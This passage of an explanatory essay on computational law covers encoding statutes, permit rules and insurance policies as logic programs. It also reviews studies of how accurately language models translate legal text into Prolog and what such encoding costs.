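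Adding `~offence(P)` to the fee rule would fix this case, but the author would have to revise that rule for every new ground of revocation. It is more robust to store revocations as facts in their own right:

```
year_end :: licence(P) & offence(P) ==> revoked(P)

licensed(P) :- licence(P) & ~revoked(P)
```

The two year-end rules no longer make conflicting changes to the same fact. Rosa's payment still adds a `licence` fact for her, but she does not count as licensed until another operation lifts the revocation.

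### Deadlines and earlier versions of the law

Conditions refer only to the current dataset. Once a step is over, no rule can ask what was true before it, so the author must store anything about the past that may matter later. A 30-day limit for deciding applications requires the filing date, today's date and an action that advances the calendar. With numbered days it might look like this:

```
tick :: today(D) & evaluate(plus(D,1),E) ==> ~today(D) & today(E)

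overdue(A) :- pending(A,S,N) & filed(A,D) &
  evaluate(plus(D,31),L) & today(T) & leq(L,T)
```

Something outside the rules has to execute `tick` every midnight. Insurance encodings for CodeX likewise store each policy's start and end dates as facts.

Amendments need the same treatment. If the application fee rose from $40 to $55 in 2024, the author can store each amount with the years in which it applied and write a rule that selects the amount in force when the applicant filed. If the legislature changed the conditions and not just an amount, the author has to keep both the old and new rules and add a date test to each.

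Some statutes refer to an earlier state of the facts. For example, Merigoux and colleagues discuss the tax-code paragraph on surviving spouses who sell their home. The sale must take place within two years of the death, and the couple must have met the conditions for the $500,000 limit immediately before the death. In Epilog, the facts about marriage, ownership and use of the home would all need dates so that the rules could test whether the couple met those conditions at that time.

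The *situation calculus*, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963, avoids this by giving every state a name. One can write that block `c` is clear in state `s0` and still ask about `s0` after any number of actions. But Bonner and Kifer explain that one must also specify what each action leaves unchanged, for example that moving block `a` does not affect whether `c` is clear. This is the *frame problem*, and early solutions required many extra rules. In Epilog, a fact stays in the dataset until an effect removes it, so one does not have to write rules for what stays the same. For most permit systems, that is probably worth the trouble of adding dates.

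### Where the approach is in use

Genesereth's lecture on operations includes demonstrations of Symbium's Portico and of Stanford's program sheets, the worksheets on which students plan their degrees. He says the sheets track requirements, add up units without counting any twice, check prerequisites and prevent students from taking mutually exclusive courses. These rules suit the method well because they concern things the university already records.

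The architect can also use Portico's explanation of why it rejected a plan to work out what to change. The shadow line was 22 cm over the limit, so lowering the building or moving it back by that amount would be enough.

Project CALC, an earlier CodeX project under the legal scholar Harry Surden, had a similar aim. It set out to build compliance checks into architects' design software, so that architects would learn of a problem before submitting their plans. In his talk to journalists, Genesereth calls it "a great example of embedded law", but says the team never completed it because of limited funding.

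Symbium has gone furthest commercially. Symbium's *our story* lists Leila Banijamali, Abhijeet Mohapatra and Genesereth as its founders and notes that it was a finalist for a 2022 Prolog prize. Its main product now issues permits for solar panels and similar home projects. SB 379, a 2022 California law, helped create the market by requiring cities and counties to automate residential solar permits. According to the City of Rohnert Park's *solar permits* page, the purpose of its system is to comply with that law. Since October 2024, the system has covered only rooftop installations on single-family houses and duplexes. Culver City followed in February 2026. Applicants there answer questions about the planned installation and, according to the City of Culver City's *Expedited Solar Permits* page, receive an analysis of why a project does or does not meet the code.

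The largest figures come from Symbium, which counts more than 39 Californian jurisdictions in *What is SB379?*. On its home page, the company also claims to have saved contractors and city staff over 3.5 million "project hours", but it doesn't show how it calculated that number.

City officials give much smaller numbers. According to *No lines, no paperwork Bakersfield permits go digital*, a September 2025 local television report by KERO, Bakersfield processed over 500 permits in a six-month pilot. The city manager said that "instant" meant 10 to 15 minutes for the whole permit. In *AI is shaking up local permitting processes*, a 2026 magazine article, Lorinc quotes the city's development services director, who said a review used to take staff 30 minutes to an hour. The pilot therefore saved perhaps 250 to 500 review hours. Even at the higher figure, it would take 7,000 such pilots to save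 Symbium's 3.5 million hours, so the company must be counting much more than review time, perhaps including the days that contractors spend waiting. Some of Bakersfield's improvement also made up for an earlier slowdown, because average processing times for solar permits had risen after the city switched from paper to digital forms in 2023.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Banijamali told KERO that the system is always 100 per cent accurate, and that the company tests it with the city to make sure it gives the same response every time. Consistency is an advantage of rules over a language model, but a wrongly encoded rule gives the same wrong answer every time. Lorinc quotes a housing policy specialist who put AI permitting platforms in general at "probably 80 to 90% accurate". Neither Banijamali nor the specialist cites a study.

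State statistics do not show how widely cities use Symbium. The California Energy Commission's *Residential Solar Permit Reporting User Guide* (2023) instructs local governments to report one total for all automated permits, whether processed with Symbium, its competitor SolarAPP+ or a comparable system.

In 2021, before most of this happened, Merigoux and colleagues wrote that logic programming "never took hold in the industry" or in the large organisations that manage legal expert systems. Citing earlier work by Leigh, they blamed the difficulty of translating law into code and the social gap between lawyers and programmers. They were introducing a rival language, but they had also interviewed lawyers and programmers inside a French administration. Symbium is a partial counterexample, but it works in a field where the rules are mostly measurable and a state mandate created demand. Merigoux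 and colleagues had in mind organisations that administer taxes and benefits for whole countries, whereas Symbium names local building departments and solar contractors as its customers.

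## Interpreting the legal text and checking the encoding

Someone has to decide what the legal text means before anyone can encode it as rules. In his talk to journalists, Genesereth aligns computational law with *legal formalism*, which treats the written law as definitive. Formalism assumes that the people who wrote the law have already weighed everything that matters, so nobody needs to weigh it again in each case. *Legal realism* lets judges balance the interests of the people before them, which Genesereth says computational law does not allow for.

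He therefore expects the method to work better in civil-law countries, where courts take statutes more or less literally, than in common-law countries, where judges also develop the law. But he finds that the United States also has many *categorical* statutes, which leave judges little discretion, in areas such as workplace safety and intellectual property. He thinks regulators might write more such rules once software can apply them.

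The wording of a rule probably matters more than the country's legal tradition. Germany, a civil-law country, sets hospitals a minimum volume for certain procedures. The threshold is a number, but a hospital site below it may still be entitled to operate, depending on whether health insurers have "justified substantial doubts". In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) found that the share of below-threshold sites with an entitlement rose from 34 to 64 per cent within four years of decisions. Bae concludes that nobody can encode this judgement.

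### Vague words and unforeseen exceptions

Genesereth's example of a rule that looks simple is a town's ban on vehicles in the park. In Epilog it takes one line:

```
illegal(X) :- in_park(X) & vehicle(X)
```

The line does not settle whether a bicycle, a skateboard, a pushchair or a horse is a vehicle, or whether a helicopter hovering ten feet up is in the park. Lawyers call this vagueness about what a word covers *open texture*. Genesereth gives two reasons why drafters don't just define the word. New inventions, such as the motorised skateboard, make definitions out of date, and politicians sometimes leave a term vague on purpose so that they can agree on a text and let the courts decide the rest.

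Even when a rule is as precise as a speed limit, many people would excuse a man who slightly exceeds it while driving his pregnant wife to hospital. Legislators cannot foresee every such case, and listing all the ones they did foresee would make a statute very hard to use.

Genesereth also quotes Edwina Rissland, a pioneer of research on AI and law: "Law is not a matter of simply applying rules to facts via modus ponens". Modus ponens is the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", which an Epilog interpreter repeats until it has an answer. Judges also compare a case with earlier ones, and they may have to interpret the facts themselves. Genesereth concedes that computational law "simply cannot be applied" where a case calls for reasoning by analogy or induction. He makes an exception for questions on which courts have ruled so often that their decisions amount to a rule. If they had consistently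 held that motorised skateboards are vehicles, the author could add this:

```
vehicle(X) :- skateboard(X) & motorised(X)
```

Where no such rulings exist, Genesereth would let users judge the vague terms when they enter the facts. This works if the user has the authority to decide, as the minister does under the British Nationality Act. It does little for a skateboarder who wants to know whether she may enter the park, because she would have to decide for herself whether a skateboard is a vehicle. Two users may also classify the same skateboard differently, and each will get a complete derivation supporting their result. Because Epilog treats missing facts as false, a user who skips the question gets the same answer as one who decides that a skateboard is not a vehicle.

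Authors can also avoid texts that are full of such terms. This is sound advice, but it rules out some of the law in the fields Genesereth lists as promising. Privacy is one of those fields, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows some uses of personal data for "legitimate interests", a phrase at least as open to interpretation as "vehicle".

Genesereth's most general reply is that an imperfect encoding can still be a useful approximation. He says Newton's mechanics is wrong but works for "99.99%" of daily life, and we have special techniques for the rest. In law, the courts handle the remaining cases. He describes their work as debugging, because a precedent corrects the rule for later cases.

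The comparison with Newton's theory makes encoded law look more reliable than it is. Physicists know in advance where the theory breaks down and by how much, whereas an encoded rule gives no sign that a case lies outside its range. Courts correct only the errors that somebody brings to them, and a homeowner whom a program wrongly refuses may build a smaller extension rather than go to court. The reply is strongest for software that gives advice, but in the same lecture Genesereth imagines a car that reports its driver's speeding to the authorities. The man on his way to the hospital would then be in trouble before any court had considered his excuse.

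### One insurance benefit in Epilog

Insurance avoids some of these difficulties because insurers already write their policies as lists of conditions. In *Why a Logic Programming Approach Works for Automating Insurance Contracts*, Goodenough and Genesereth call insurance a "trigger" contract, meaning that the insurer pays if certain facts are present and certain disqualifying facts are absent. They want to turn policies into *computable contracts*, which are precise enough to give definite answers about clearly described circumstances.

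CodeX explained how to do this in its 2024 guide for participants in an encoding event. Their programs had to run on the CodeX Insurance Analyst, a system that determines whether a policy covers a claim. Each program defines a relation `covers(P,C)`, which holds if policy P covers claim C. The guide's example is an imaginary policy whose Benefit A covers accidents in North America and whose Benefit B covers accidents in Africa. With shorter names for the relations, the rule for Benefit A is:

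```
covers(P,C) :- benefit(P,a) & insured(P,X) & claimant(C,X) &
  accident_country(C,N) & continent(N,north_america)
```

Suppose Ann has this benefit and breaks her leg in Canada. Her claim supplies the facts that she is the claimant and that the accident happened in Canada. The fact that Canada is in North America is the same for every claim, so the author stores it in a separate "world" dataset, which the system merges with the claim before it evaluates the rule. Another file lists the claim facts the program needs.

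Goodenough and Genesereth break an insurance bargain down into five questions, which show how much a real policy would add:

| Question | Benefit A |
|---|---|
| Is the contract in effect? | The rule does not check |
| Has the customer met any continuing conditions? | The example has none |
| Has an event triggered payment? | An accident in North America |
| Does an exclusion apply? | The example has none |
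| How much does the insurer owe? | Outside the `covers` relation |

As it stands, the rule would cover an accident that happened two years before Ann bought the policy. With numbered dates, the missing test might look like this:

```
in_effect(P,C) :- startdate(P,S) & enddate(P,E) &
  accident_date(C,D) & leq(S,D) & leq(D,E)
```

The author would add `in_effect(P,C)` to the conditions of `covers`, along with `~excluded(C)` for the exclusions.

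CodeX's platform checks whether a policy covers a claim but doesn't calculate the payout. Goodenough and Genesereth say that a logic program can do both. Without the amount, "covered" may mislead a customer whose loss is smaller than the deductible, the part of a loss that customers bear themselves.

The platform also requires a separate program for each benefit. This keeps programs short, but an exclusion that applies to the whole policy has to go into every one.

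### Arguing that an encoding is correct

CodeX asked participants to submit "Evidence of Correctness" with each program, but said this could not be a proof. The guide quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A proof would have to start from an exact statement of what the policy means, and that statement would itself be an encoding. Participants therefore had to persuade a reader who could compare the program with the policy.

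The guide's main advice is to record every judgement call. Insurers often define a term by giving examples, without indicating whether the list is exhaustive. Imagine a policy that excludes "hazardous sports, including skydiving and bungee jumping":

```
excluded(C) :- activity(C,skydiving)
excluded(C) :- activity(C,bungee_jumping)
```

With these rules, the insurer pays for a base-jumping accident because base jumping is not on the list of excluded sports. The list is exhaustive by default, even if the author of the rules never considered whether it should be. An author who reads the list as open needs a relation such as `hazardous_sport`, which a claims adjuster fills in case by case. An author at an insurance company could ask whoever drafted the policy which reading was intended. Participants in the event could not, so CodeX wanted to know which readings they had considered and why they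 chose one.

Facts about the world can also contain hidden judgement calls. The rule for Benefit A assigns a whole country to one continent, so an accident in Hawaii, a US state in the middle of the Pacific, counts as North American.

The guide also recommends citing the passage behind each part of the program, so that a reader can go through the policy and notice what the author left out. Test claims should include some that the policy covers and some that it doesn't. For Benefit A, a claim for Ann's accident in Canada should succeed. A claim for the same accident in Kenya should fail, and so should a claim that Ben makes on Ann's policy.

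Such tests would not have caught a missing rule for the flood exclusion on page 112 of Genesereth's own insurance contract. An author who missed that page would write neither a rule nor a test for the exclusion, so `~excluded(C)` would hold for every flood claim. CodeX therefore asked participants to show that they had searched the entire policy for exclusions.

Bae avoids this blind spot by checking rules against records that other people made. South Korea classifies companies as small or medium-sized enterprises partly by revenue, and listed companies state their status in their annual reports. Bae encoded the law by hand and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements. The two agreed in 89.1 per cent of cases overall, but in only 76.8 per cent of those where a company's revenue was within 20 per cent of the ceiling.

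For the years 2015 to 2017, agreement rose from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent after Bae added a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status. That provision is in the addenda to an amendment rather than the main text of the statute, so it is easy to miss for the same reason as the flood exclusion.

Most of the remaining disagreement probably has causes other than misreading the law. In a sample of 60 such cases, Bae traced about a third to ownership requirements that the encoding left out, and about a quarter to events before the data began. The records also show only how companies applied the law, and companies make mistakes. But they let Bae test an interpretation, which test claims written from that same interpretation could not do. One clause has two plausible readings that give different results in 189 cases, and the companies' statements supported Bae's reading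 in 130 of them.

### Language models as encoders

In 2021 Genesereth thought it impractical to have software read the legal text, partly because the technology was unreliable. He said it was good enough for setting timers but not for complex information. That part of his objection is now out of date, because large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a policy or statute and write a logic program from it.

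His other reason was that language is ambiguous. "There is a girl in the room with a telescope" could mean that either the girl or the room has the telescope. Better software cannot settle this from the sentence alone, and a human encoder also has to look for context or make a choice. This ambiguity is a reason to record interpretations and make someone responsible for them, whether a person or software writes the program.

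*Equitable Access to Justice* (Kant, Kant and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which CodeX researchers gave two OpenAI models a simplified hospital policy from the insurer Chubb. Each model translated the policy into Prolog, then turned nine questions about coverage into queries for its own program. Over ten trials, the programs from o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that worked through a problem before answering, gave correct results for 83 per cent of the claims. The figure for GPT-4o was 27 per cent, partly because four of its ten policy programs had invalid syntax and scored zero. Since each model encoded both the policy and the claims, the scores do not show which encoding caused the errors.

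One clause required a medical check-up within six months and written confirmation of it within seven. GPT-4o left out the confirmation. The o1-preview model included both and converted the limits into 183 and 213 days. This conversion is not exact. Six months from 1 January is only 181 days, so the program would accept a check-up on day 182 even though it would be late.

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, then compared three ways of using a model. They asked it about the claims directly, had it encode everything unaided, or gave it expert documentation of the facts and helper rules that its program could use. They also tried this guided method on two fertility benefits from Stanford's student health plan, which CodeX had already encoded by hand in Epilog. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

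| Model | Chubb, asked directly | Chubb, unaided program | Chubb, guided program | Fertility benefits, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 60 | 100 | 56 and 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 63 | 73 | 72 and 47 |
| o3-mini | – | – | 100 | 58 and 72 |
| o1-preview, then o1 for guided | 88 | 89 | 100 | 95 and 87 |

Six of the seven models that worked without guidance did worse when they wrote a program than when they answered the questions directly. Guidance helped a great deal, but it made the task smaller, because the researchers supplied the Chubb test claims in Prolog and the models had only the policy to encode. The fertility benefits were harder. One clause, for instance, sets one requirement for women from the age of 39 and another from 40, and GPT-4o's first program omitted the requirement that starts at 39.

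### What encoding costs

Kant, in *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI*, argues for having a model write a program once instead of asking it about every claim. The program then decides claims at almost no cost, and people can trace its decisions. However, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put the price of running models at under a dollar per question and found that mistakes cost far more.

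They used 100 invented tax cases and nine sections of the American tax code, which researchers had edited to remove ambiguities and translated into Prolog by hand. For each method they calculated a break-even price, the average cost per case to a firm that pays for its own errors. This firm bears any overpayment in full, pays a 20 per cent penalty on large underpayments, and spends $270, the average American's filing cost, whenever the system gives no answer.

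| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| o3 writes rules and facts in Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 writes only the facts, using hand-encoded rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

The first two methods got almost the same number of cases right, but direct answers cost six times as much because the errors were more expensive. With hand-encoded rules, the five unanswered cases account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so the nine wrong answers cost little.

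The lowest price excludes the cost of encoding the statute and the example cases that GPT-5 received. If that work cost a hypothetical $1 million, the savings over o3's method would cover it after about 32,000 tax returns. Federal income tax easily exceeds that number of cases, but a town's parking rules might not. The statute had also been edited, which removed the need for the interpretive work described at the start of this section.

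Choosing the right rule is harder for models than writing valid code, at least in some fields. In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models write Prolog from the statute and the facts, without a ready-made encoding. The best result on 35 tax cases selected for difficulty was 44.4 per cent. Among the hard housing-law cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, more than nine in ten failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations that they failed on every attempt, the most common error was recording the facts wrongly.

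A Dutch study comes closest to the permit systems that Symbium sells. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used 95 expert-written models from a government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode switched off, wrote versions from the legal text. When it also received the experts' list of inputs and outputs, its versions resembled theirs much more closely. Graus could run 58 of these and found that they gave the experts' answer in 51 to 53 per cent of test scenarios. When only the best of five attempts was counted, a third matched the experts completely. But an agency without an expert version could not easily tell which attempt was best.

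### When encoders disagree

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared encodings with each other instead of with a reference version. They had nine language models formalize ten provisions of EU law, then used a logic solver to find every combination of facts on which two versions disagreed. Only about half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare were logically equivalent. If anything, versions that shared more of their structure disagreed slightly more often, so a reviewer cannot rely on reading them side by side to tell whether they are equivalent.

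Some of the disagreements were about the law itself. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Four models' versions exempt any use in law enforcement, while four others exempt it only if the police acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, disagree about the same clause. The text is ambiguous, as in Genesereth's telescope problem, and more capable models would not remove the ambiguity.

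Another disagreement came from a mistake by the model Kimi K2.5. Under a directive on unfair contract terms, either of two conditions is enough to show that a company did not negotiate a term individually, but Kimi's version required both. Comparing the models' versions revealed the error because other models got it right, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Bae cites work by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people also encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently from one another unless they first agreed on the key terms.

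In November 2026, Bae also had four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, encode the Korean law. For three of them, Bae's method of selecting the relevant provisions appeared to help more when the results were compared with Bae's own encoding than when they were compared with the companies' records. Bae notes that the test's design partly explains this difference. The difference is still a reason to treat the insurance and permit scores with care, because they also measure agreement with an expert's reading.

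Genesereth's colleagues now present encoded law as something language models need. Stanford Law School's *Computational Law as a Blueprint for AI Reasoning* (2026) announced an April panel that included Vinay Chaudhri, Genesereth's co-author, and Abhijeet Mohapatra of Symbium. According to the announcement, good test scores do not prove that a model reasons soundly, whereas people can inspect the knowledge in a system with explicit rules and verify its conclusions. Encoded law might therefore serve as an "anchor" for models, combining their scale with the guarantees of logic.

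Those guarantees do not cover the encoding itself, and a solver would apply Kimi K2.5's mistaken "both" as faithfully as the correct "either".
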